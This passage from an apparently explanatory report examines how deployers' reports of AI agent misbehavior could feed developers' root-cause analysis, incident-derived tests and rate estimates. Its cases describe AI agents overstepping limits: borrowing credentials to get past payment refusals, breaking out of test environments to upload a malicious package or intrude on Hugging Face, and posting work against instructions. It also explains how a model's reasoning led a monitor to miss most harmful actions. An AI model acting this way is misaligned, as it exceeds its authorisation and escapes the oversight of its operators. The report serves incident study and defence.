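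This is a good answer, but it works only if records of the facts survive and the victim knows what to ask for. A company that shields its report and deletes its logs hides both the facts and the information a victim would need to ask for them. The law could therefore require companies to keep the logs in return for protection, and to tell affected customers about the event directly. It could also withdraw protection for deliberate violations and crimes, as the aviation system does.

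Earlier near misses are a harder case. A customer who loses money in September may need to prove that the bank knew in March what its agents were likely to do. The March log would record two refusals and a borrowed credential, but it might not show that anyone at the bank had understood them. The shielded report might be the best proof that someone had, so protecting it would make the customer's case harder to win. But if the bank had reported in March and the developer had changed the model, the customer might not have lost the money.

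Near misses are still the best place for lawmakers to start. They could protect reports of near misses first and leave harmful incidents under the ordinary rules of discovery. Because nobody is hurt in a near miss, protecting these reports takes less away from victims than protecting reports of harmful incidents would. Wei and Heim also find a consensus in the research that companies and people who report their own near misses should not be punished.

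## How a report becomes a repair or a test

Suppose the hypothetical bank overcomes its legal concerns and sends the developer its record of the payment-repair agent's run, with placeholders for the customer and the credentials. The developer then has to decide whether the report matters, find the cause, reproduce the behavior and build a test that works on other models. In 2026, developers did all of this with incidents from their own tests and offices. There seems to be no public case in which a business customer's report about its own agent led a developer to change a model or an evaluation.

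A few cases come close. Replit separated its test and live databases after a customer complained in public, but that changed the platform around the model. Ezell and colleagues describe how Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, a flaw that let a malicious email extract private data through its Copilot agent, after security researchers reported it. There may be other cases that never became public, since a developer and its customer would usually settle such matters in private.

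### Deciding whether the report matters

The developer first needs the model version, the request's reference number and a short account of what the bank had authorized. The reference number helps only while the developer still has its own copy of the run. After that, the developer depends on the bank's logs. EU law requires some deployers to keep logs for six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that even this may be too short if an attacker compromised the agent gradually.

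Under OpenAI's response plan for AI safety incidents, automated monitors, employees or end users can flag an incident, and a team then assesses its cause, scope and impact, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. But a bank's report of a blocked payment could easily go to customer support instead, where someone blames the bank's loose permissions and closes the case.

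Developers can also misjudge much more serious events. In July, Anthropic described three break-ins by its models during cybersecurity tests as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. After a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It also concluded that it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed. If Anthropic had stopped investigating in July, it might have fixed the network settings without changing the model.

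The payment-repair case seems similar to one Anthropic has already reported. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an internal log of misbehavior by the company's coding agent. In one entry, an agent hit an authentication error and searched settings files for other credentials. Anthropic calls this "overeager" behavior, meaning the agent is trying to help but goes further than the user would approve. It distinguishes this from honest mistakes, from attacks that plant instructions in what the agent reads, and from a model that pursues a goal of its own.

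### The evidence needed to find a cause

Ezell and colleagues offer the fullest framework for the next step. It sorts the causes of an agent incident into three groups:

- **System factors** come from how people built the agent: its training data and feedback, its learning methods, its standing instructions (the system prompt), and its scaffolding, the code that connects the model to its tools.
- **Contextual factors** come from the particular job: how someone defined the task, which tools the agent had, and what information it could find.
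- **Cognitive errors** are visible failures in what the agent did. It can fail to notice something, misunderstand it, choose badly, or carry out a good choice wrongly.

System and contextual factors help produce the cognitive error, which comes last in the chain. The payment-repair agent might have overlooked the reason for the refusal, mistaken the refusal for a technical fault, or understood the refusal and decided to get around it. The term "cognitive" does not imply that the agent thinks like a person.

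Different evidence helps to identify each group.

| Evidence | Examples | What it helps to identify |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | System prompt, records from the scaffolding | System factors |
| Activity logs | User's request, documents and web pages the agent read | Contextual factors |
| Activity logs | Written reasoning, actions, times and identifiers | All three |
| System documentation | Training details, code, log of recent changes | System factors |
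| System access | Exact version, settings, a way to run the model | All three, mostly by allowing a rerun |
| Tool information | What each tool permits, how the agent got access, errors, the tool's state before and after | Contextual factors |

Ezell and colleagues propose that the report itself include the exact version, basic facts about the tools and a redacted log. Developers and deployers would keep the complete logs and the more sensitive documents for investigators who ask.

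Even if the bank and the developer pool their information, the cause can be hard to find. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter its users, OpenAI suspected that the cause was a combination of several changes that had each looked beneficial.

### Model, harness or bank?

The framework classifies causes but doesn't identify which company should fix them. Scaffolding, for instance, is a system factor, but here the bank wrote it as part of the harness. The two refusals and the borrowed credential could have at least three explanations.

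| | The model | The harness | The bank's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | The agent read that the payment was over its limit and looked for a credential with a higher one | The harness shortened the refusal to "credential rejected", so the agent looked for one that worked | An old instruction told the agent to try other credentials if one failed |
| Type of error | Bad decision | Missing information | Perhaps none, since the agent did as it was told |
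| Best evidence | The agent's reasoning, and reruns in other harnesses | The payment system's own log | The full instructions and who approved them |
| Repair | Change the training | Pass on the whole message | Correct the instruction and lock the folder |

The developer could easily misjudge the second case. Its copy of the run contains only the text the harness sent to the model, so the developer would see an agent reacting to a faulty credential. The missing words are in the payment system's log, which the bank would have to check.

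An investigator can also stop too soon. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) defines the root cause as the first departure from a correct run, and finds that language models reading long logs tend to settle on a plausible failure before looking at all the evidence. In the payment-repair run, the obvious failure is the agent's use of the borrowed credential, but the first departure may have come earlier, when the agent opened the settings folder.

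Records of successful runs can also help find the cause, and some of the methods surveyed in *Agent System Operations* (2026) compare failed runs with successful ones. If the same agent has hit the limit on 300 other nights and passed the payment to staff each time, the bank should send a few of those records too, because whatever was different on the night it failed is a good candidate for the cause.

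### Making it happen again

A trace shows what the agent did but not what it would have done if something had been different. To find out, an investigator can restart the model from a point in the trace, change one detail and see whether the behavior changes.

Anthropic reran the most worrying of the break-ins, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. It edited the trace just before the model committed to the plan, to make it clearer that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model still acted outside its test environment about 45% of the time, as it had before the edit, so missing information could not fully explain the behavior. The model stopped uploading the package by the original route only when told explicitly that the target was a live machine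 on the public internet.

In another experiment, Anthropic inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope, and the model stopped at once in 90% of reruns. When the reminder came three turns earlier, the model stopped in only 40%. A bank's harness might therefore work better if it repeats the payment limit after each refusal instead of stating it once at the start.

A rerun can also fail because the developer has replaced the model version or the folder has changed since that night. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) notes that the company's replays did not always reproduce the original misbehavior, because models behave partly at random and the company could not rebuild the environment perfectly. If an agent borrows a credential in 5% of runs, there is a 36% chance (0.95^20) that it won't do so in any of 20 reruns. The developer would need about 60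 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The tools are often the hardest part to rebuild. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to simulate them, drawing on about 120,000 runs of OpenAI's coding agent by OpenAI employees. A second model tried to tell real runs from simulated ones. At first, it mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce, when the simulating model also had the original run, the code as it was at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

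A bank is unlikely to give a developer even read-only access to its live payment system. But to reproduce the payment-repair case, the developer needs only a small imitation of that system, with one limit, two credentials and a folder. The bank could describe these without revealing any real details.

### From one event to a general test

A test that copies the bank's event exactly would mostly show whether models misbehave with €48,000 payments. A more general test would vary the details but keep the situation, in which an agent can't finish a task with the access it has, could get around the obstacle in an unauthorized way, and can always hand the task to a person. The agent might correct hospital bills in one version and publish software in another. Some versions should authorize the second credential, because a model that gives up whenever it meets an error would pass the other versions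 but be useless at work.

Anthropic turned the 2026 incidents into three such scenarios and made them a standard part of its testing before release. One is a hacking exercise that can only be solved by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, and the rates for the other seven models ranged from 12% to 39%. This scenario also tests for behavior that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had reported from its own cybersecurity testing. This is the clearest public example of a developer using an outside organization's observation in its tests, though AISI is an evaluator rather than a customer using agents for ordinary work.

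The second scenario is closer to the bank's. It gives agents ordinary software and data-engineering tasks that they can't complete without probing or breaking the limits of their environment. The rate of attempts ranged from 0% for Claude Mythos 5.1 to 70% for the older Sonnet 4.6. The third scenario imitates OpenAI's intrusion at Hugging Face. None of Anthropic's released models carried out the attack, but a version that Anthropic trained to exploit flawed tasks did so in 38% of runs.

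These percentages don't predict how often the models misbehave at work. An automated auditor was trying to provoke the models, and in the hacking exercise they took severely harmful actions only when they seemed to believe the situation was somehow fake. The comparison between models is more informative, although Anthropic is cautious about the exact ranking.

OpenAI responded similarly after a model built for very long tasks got around restrictions during internal use. The company paused access, wrote what it calls "incident-derived evaluations", trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, and added a monitor that reviews the whole run. It then replayed some of the old situations and restored limited access. OpenAI says the model's improvement on these evaluations led to safer behavior in real use, though it gives no figures.

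Even a small collection of real events can be valuable. To test the classifier that approves or blocks its coding agent's actions, Anthropic assembled 52 overeager actions from real sessions, mostly its employees'. The classifier missed about nine of them (17%). In most of those cases, it recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic says the set is small because each example requires an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to capture and label it. If forty banks each contributed one well-documented near miss, the set would nearly double.

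### Tests built from ordinary traffic

A developer can also build tests from customers' conversations without waiting for a report. Williams and colleagues took about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, deleted the last answer from each and had a newer model write a replacement. They used automated graders to check for 20 kinds of misbehavior, then compared the results with what happened after release.

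When the rate of a kind of misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. It could be compared with OpenAI's existing tests only on forbidden content, such as sexual material, where the method was right 92% of the time and the existing tests 54%. Those tests use prompts that had caused misbehavior before, much as a test built from deployers' reports would. So such a test can check for a known failure but may be of little use for telling whether that failure is becoming more common.

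Overall, the new method predicted rates no better than assuming that nothing would change. It also underestimated how often the model would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual figure was 35.2.

Realism is the main advantage. A model labeled at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real traffic, and its rate for the rewritten conversations was close to the rate for real traffic. Evaluators can use real records to check their own tests in the same way. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) uses records of AISI staff working with Claude Code, so AISI is both a deployer and an evaluator.

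The 1.3 million conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They exclude business accounts and everything sent through the API, so they could not have included the payment-repair agent's activity. Deployers' reports may be the only substitute for such data on agents inside companies.

### Are these reports mostly about bad configuration?

Developers could reasonably object that most deployers' reports would reveal careless settings. If a bank leaves a credential where its agent can read it, for example, retraining the agent won't restrict access to the folder. An engineer may spend a month investigating forty such reports and only be able to refer the banks to the documentation.

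If the same behavior turns up in many different harnesses, that is a good reason to look at the model, but it doesn't prove that the model is responsible. The forty banks may have bought the same payment software or copied the same sample instructions. Running several models in several harnesses is a better test. In this invented example, each number is how many runs out of 100 include an attempt to use the second credential.

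| | Bank's harness | Bank's harness, with the full error message | Hospital's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 12 | 15 |
| Model B | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Model A borrows credentials more often in every setting, and only its developer can fix that. The shortened error message makes the problem more than twice as bad, and the bank can fix that today. Arguing about which is the real cause would waste time. Anthropic's scenarios suggest that the model matters a great deal, because models behaved very differently on the same kind of task. OpenAI's comparison of a bare test environment with ChatGPT's harness suggests that the surroundings do too.

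Reports about configuration can also help developers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June, about half of active users of the tool's command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without approval, and nearly all of these users had rules broad enough to allow almost anything. When a mistake is this common, the developer should probably change the product. Anthropic's auto mode now ignores the broadest of these rules.

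### Changing the model or what surrounds it

The bank can lock a folder in an afternoon, but changing a model takes much longer and can have side effects. Anthropic's account of Mythos 5 shows how difficult it can be to decide whether to make such a change. Anthropic had early versions of training exercises in which a legitimate obstacle made the task impossible and the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these exercises and another without them. Employees found the version trained without them more usable, and Anthropic released that one.

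Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. In a later experiment, it trained a copy of the model with more of these exercises and scored its biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. The copy averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic still found no single root cause. A deployer could have reported the behavior, but only the developer could have connected it to the missing exercises.

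Developers can often change the monitoring sooner. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the break-in, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic hid the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

A developer also needs to check that a repair works on more than the reported case. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, gave Anthropic a set of synthetic attacks that had got past the auto-mode classifier. Anthropic improved the classifier, and Apollo tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Banks could make the same kind of test possible by giving some examples of a problem to the developer and others only to an evaluator.

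### Keeping a published test useful

If a developer or an exchange such as SAFE publishes a test, the text may end up in later models' training data. A model might then recognize the payment-repair scenario and pass without behaving any better when it finds a credential elsewhere. Developers could also train on the test deliberately, which might fix the behavior but would make a good score much harder to interpret.

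A model that can search the web can use published material it wasn't trained on. One of OpenAI's models made an improvement in a public contest to train a small language model in fewer steps, and posted its method on GitHub against instructions. When another company later tested Claude Opus 4.7 on the same contest, Claude found the post, used the method and credited it, according to OpenAI.

Keeping every test secret would also be a mistake, because banks could not use the tests to check their own harnesses. A reasonable compromise is to publish a description and a few examples, and have an evaluator keep the rest secret and write new versions regularly. Anthropic published the full Mythos 5 transcript so that others could study it, which is valuable for research but makes that exact scenario a poor test for future models.

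### Telling other companies

Once the developer understands the problem, other deployers need to know which versions are affected, what to look for in their logs and what to change until a repair is ready. In the payment-repair case, the developer could send a short notice asking them to search for runs where an agent used a second credential after a refusal, and to move credentials out of folders that agents can read. If many customers use zero retention, the developer can't look for similar cases itself and would have to send the notice to all of them.

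Developers already contact business customers about product changes. Anthropic, for example, promised to email the administrators of enterprise accounts before making auto mode the default for those accounts. But to learn about misbehavior, deployers mostly depend on what developers publish. On August 26, OpenAI and two independent research firms released technical reports on the Hugging Face intrusion, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic says it is setting up a regular reporting process, with criteria for what it will report and when.

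These reports are much more detailed than a notice would be, but a bank's security team has to find them and work out how they apply to its own agents. In September, OpenAI acknowledged that the industry "does not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misaligned behavior, including in deployment, as CTech reported.

The bank that sent the report should also get an answer, even if the developer decides the model was not at fault. If the cause was a shortened error message, the bank needs to know before its other agents run into the same problem. An employee who spends a day preparing a trace and never hears back is unlikely to prepare another.

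## What partial reports can show about how often agents misbehave

If banks did send such reports, developers and regulators would soon want to know how often agents overstep. They couldn't tell from the number of reports alone, because ten reports could come from a thousand runs or a billion. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a raw count combines how much people use a system, how often it causes harm per use, and how likely anyone is to notice and report the harm.

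Exposure is the amount of use during which an event could have occurred, such as the number of agent runs. The detection probability is the chance that somebody notices an event that happened. The reporting probability is the chance that whoever noticed it then reports it. Together they give

expected reports = runs × events per run × detection probability × reporting probability

### One event in 100,000 runs

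Suppose an agent uses another program's credential once in 100,000 runs, on average. An evaluator that tests the agent 10,000 times and detects every violation that occurs has about a 9.5% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.99999^10,000).

Fifty deployers with 40,000 runs each have 2 million runs in total. At a rate of one event per 100,000 runs, they would have about 20 events. If they detect 10% of these and report 20% of what they detect, the expected number of reports is 0.4. The developer would then have a 33% chance (1 − e^−0.4) of receiving at least one report.

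The developer would underestimate the rate if it took that silence to mean that no events had occurred and applied the statistical rule of three. Under this rule, if something has not happened in n independent runs, its rate is probably below 3/n. Solving (1 − r)^n = 0.05, where r is the rate per run, gives a limit of roughly 3/n, and at any higher rate the chance of n clean runs would be less than 5%. For 2 million runs, the upper limit is 1.5 events per million, but the true rate in the example is 10 per million.

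Because only 2% of events turn into reports, 2 million runs without a report should count as about 40,000 closely watched runs, not 2 million. The corrected upper limit is 75 events per million runs, which is consistent with the true rate but not very reassuring. The deployers have 200 times as many runs as the evaluator, but their lack of reports is only four times as informative as the evaluator's 10,000 clean test runs.

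The table repeats the calculation with other assumptions. The true rate is always 10 per million.

| Events detected | Detected events reported | Expected reports | Chance of any report | Upper limit if nobody reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 20 | Almost 100% | 1.5 per million |
| 50% | 50% | 5 | 99% | 6 per million |
| 10% | 20% | 0.4 | 33% | 75 per million |
| 5% | 5% | 0.05 | 5% | 600 per million |

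Nobody knows which row is closest to reality. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. The limits in the table differ by a factor of 400, so an analyst who can't rule out any of the rows should arguably give no estimate.

A deployer could measure its detection probability by planting staged violations in its traces and counting how many of them its monitor flags. Reading real runs at random would be much less efficient, since a sample of 1,000 would have only a 1% chance of including an event. An auditor could estimate the reporting probability by comparing the deployer's internal list of events with the reports it sent out.

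The calculation also assumes that events are spread evenly. If all 20 happened at one bank with an unusual harness, the chance of a report would depend mostly on whether that bank reads its logs.

### Missing losses in bank data

Researchers who study operational risk have a similar problem, because large losses are more likely than small ones to enter a database. The relationship between true and recorded losses is

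g(x) = f(x)p(x) / ∫ f(u)p(u) du

Here x is the size of a loss, f(x) is the true distribution of sizes, p(x) is the probability that a loss of size x enters the database, and g(x) is the distribution of sizes among recorded losses. The integral adds up f(u)p(u) over every possible size u, which gives the overall share of losses that enter the database. Dividing by that share makes g(x) sum to 1.

The same formula works for severity. Suppose 90% of agent events are minor and 10% are serious, and companies report 1% of the minor ones and 20% of the serious ones. Serious events then make up 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.009), or 69%, of the reports. A reader who assumed the reports were representative would overestimate the share of serious events about sevenfold.

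*Capital and Risk* (de Fontnouvelle, Dejesus-Rueff and colleagues, 2006) is the standard academic example of correcting for incomplete reporting. The researchers modeled large losses at internationally active banks using losses that had become public. They assumed that a loss became public only if it exceeded a hidden threshold that varied from case to case, and they estimated the threshold and the true loss sizes together. They concluded that banks would often hold more capital for operational risk than for market risk, the risk of losing money when prices move.

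This method corrects the mix of loss sizes but can't be used to estimate how many losses are missing. If banks became half as likely to report losses of every size, p(x) would halve everywhere, the change would cancel out of the formula, and g(x) would stay the same.

Loss sizes also seem to carry over from one bank to another better than loss frequencies do. In *External loss data helps*, Cope and Wills use ORX's data to challenge the argument that each bank's losses are too particular for pooled data to be useful. In *Operational loss scaling by exposure indicators*, Cope and Labbi tested whether the size of losses in the same data varies with region and firm size. The clearest figures are in the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Results from the 2008 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2009), which covers 10.6 million losses from 119 banks. Loss sizes were fairly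 consistent across regions, but frequencies varied a lot, even after adjusting for bank size. Japanese banks recorded far fewer losses than others.

The exercise did produce a rate: the typical bank recorded 0.82 losses of €20,000 or more per year for every €1 billion of assets. But banks that used their own statistical models recorded more losses above €100,000, relative to their size, than other banks did. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision thought this might be partly because their data collection was more mature. A bank can therefore show a higher loss rate than another because it keeps better records.

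Losses below the €20,000 threshold made up only about 10% of the money lost but 98% of the events. The threshold is therefore sensible for calculating capital, but anyone using a database with that threshold to count agents' mistakes would miss nearly all of them.

### Late discovery

Some events are missing from the data only because nobody has found them yet. In a 2020 working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, *Operational and cyber risks in the financial sector*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues measured delays in discovery using more than 700,000 ORX loss events from large banks. The table gives the averages in days.

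| Type of loss | Occurrence to discovery | Discovery to booking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology and infrastructure | 77 | 63 | 139 |
| External fraud | 117 | 81 | 199 |
| Transactions and processing | 254 | 143 | 397 |
| Improper business practices | 566 | 261 | 827 |
| All losses | 251 | 184 | 435 |

The averages leave out losses that banks never found. Banks found losses sooner in regions with stricter supervision, so a strict regulator can make recent figures look worse.

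Incident counts for the most recent period will nearly always be too low, because some incidents haven't been found yet. If banks had a constant chance of finding a processing error each day, with an average delay of 254 days, they would find only about 30% of errors within 90 days. Aldasoro and colleagues had data into early 2019 but dropped everything after 2017 for this reason. An analyst of AI agents could rarely wait that long. A blocked attempt leaves no missing money for anyone to find later, so if the bank doesn't notice it immediately, it may never do so.

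### Estimating what two channels both missed

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two sets of records to estimate how many events are missing from both. Biologists developed it to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch.

Suppose a developer receives 60 reports of borrowed credentials and an independent pool receives 40, with 12 events in both. The developer has heard about 12 of the pool's 40 events, or 30%. If it has also heard about 30% of all events, its 60 reports imply a total of 200:

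N = (60 × 40) / 12 = 200

The two channels together hold 88 different events, so an estimated total of 200 would mean that 112 more appear in neither. Allowing only for chance, a plausible range for the total is very roughly 115 to 285.

The calculation works only if the channels are independent, meaning that a report to one makes a report to the other neither more nor less likely. A bank with good logs and a permissive legal department may report everything to both, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If 24 events appeared in both channels, the formula would give 100. A bank's lawyers may instead allow only one report per event, which makes the overlap too small and the estimate too high. With an overlap of 4, the formula would give 600.

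The method also depends on recognizing when two reports describe the same event, which anonymity makes harder. If removing details from the reports causes analysts to miss three of the 12 matches, the estimate rises to 267. False alarms raise it too. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) adapts the method to disease registries that rely on error-prone signals, and a pool of agent reports would need a similar correction.

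With three or more channels, researchers can estimate some of the dependence between them. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses several reporting systems to estimate how many fatal incidents none of them recorded. But adding channels doesn't help with events that had no chance of reaching any of them. If the banks' monitors detect only 10% of borrowed credentials, and never detect certain kinds, the 200 may include only detectable events. Turning the total into a rate also requires the number of runs. Two hundred events is 10 per million if there were 20 million runs, but 1 per million if there were 200 million.

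### Trends and comparisons between models

Reports of misbehavior can rise while agents improve. Suppose that in the year after the original example, the fifty deployers double their runs to 4 million, better monitors raise detection from 10% to 50%, and the developer releases a new model that halves the true rate to 5 events per million runs. There would still be 20 events, but the expected number of reports would rise from 0.4 to 2. Anyone who saw only this fivefold increase might blame the new model.

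Mengesha and colleagues trust trends more than absolute numbers because, if detection and reporting stay the same, their effects cancel out when one period is compared with another. They would still need to know how exposure had changed. Detection and reporting are also unlikely to stay the same in a year when banks are tightening their controls and developers are adding monitors. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that public attention increases the number of reported incidents, while individual incidents may get less coverage as AI becomes routine.

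In a case study, Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They counted two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. The 2025 count came from only 12 database entries, including three composite accounts that each covered many people. One of these accounts was based on an OpenAI statement about its users, so a single company's decision to publish a figure can greatly change the apparent trend.

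Comparisons between developers have the same weakness. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents and companies' disclosures to investors, found more incidents linked to OpenAI than to any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. Both companies have enormous numbers of users. According to the study, incident databases also overrepresent large, English-speaking companies.

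Even with good exposure data, unequal reporting can distort a comparison. Researchers studying American military personnel after the 1991 Gulf War knew how many had deployed and how many had not. The recorded rates of ALS, a fatal nerve disease, were 0.57 per 100,000 people a year among those who deployed and 0.38 among the rest. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) used a capture-recapture correction for missed cases and estimated the rates at 0.76 and 0.44, which raised the ratio between them from 1.5 to 1.7. If the customers of two AI models monitored them very differently, a correction could easily reverse the models' ranking.

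California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report collisions, and it also records the miles the cars drive in autonomous mode. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) used those records to check what the AI Incident Database could show by itself. The database had 75 relevant incidents over more than ten years, with an average reporting delay of 170 days, and no incidents in 57% of months. They concluded that statistical models based on such data were inadequate for determining risk, though experts could use the models to judge whether a problem was rare, spreading or under control. They say a month with no recorded incidents should be treated as a lack of evidence, not as evidence that no incidents happened.

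### What reports can answer without exposure data

Besides proving that a behavior exists, reports can show what types of misbehavior occur, such as borrowing credentials, deleting files or hiding errors, but not how common each type is. They can also show that a problem has recurred. If a bank sees an agent borrow a credential after the developer has announced a fix, the fix didn't fully work, even if many other runs went well. A lack of new reports wouldn't show that the fix had worked.

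Verified reports set a minimum for the true number of events. They can't provide a rate, a trend or a fair comparison between models unless deployers also say how much they used each model and how closely they watched it.

The number of runs is the easiest measure of exposure to collect, but it may not be the most useful. Mengesha and colleagues define exposure as the opportunity for harm. The payment-repair agent has a reason to look for another credential only after a refusal. If one run in 1,000 includes a refusal, then one borrowed credential per 100,000 runs amounts to one per 100 refusals.

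Knowing what triggers the behavior makes it much easier to study. An evaluator using ordinary tasks would need about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the evaluator learns from a bank's report that refusals trigger it, they can put a refusal in every test, and about 300 runs would be enough, provided the agent acts in the test as it does at the bank.
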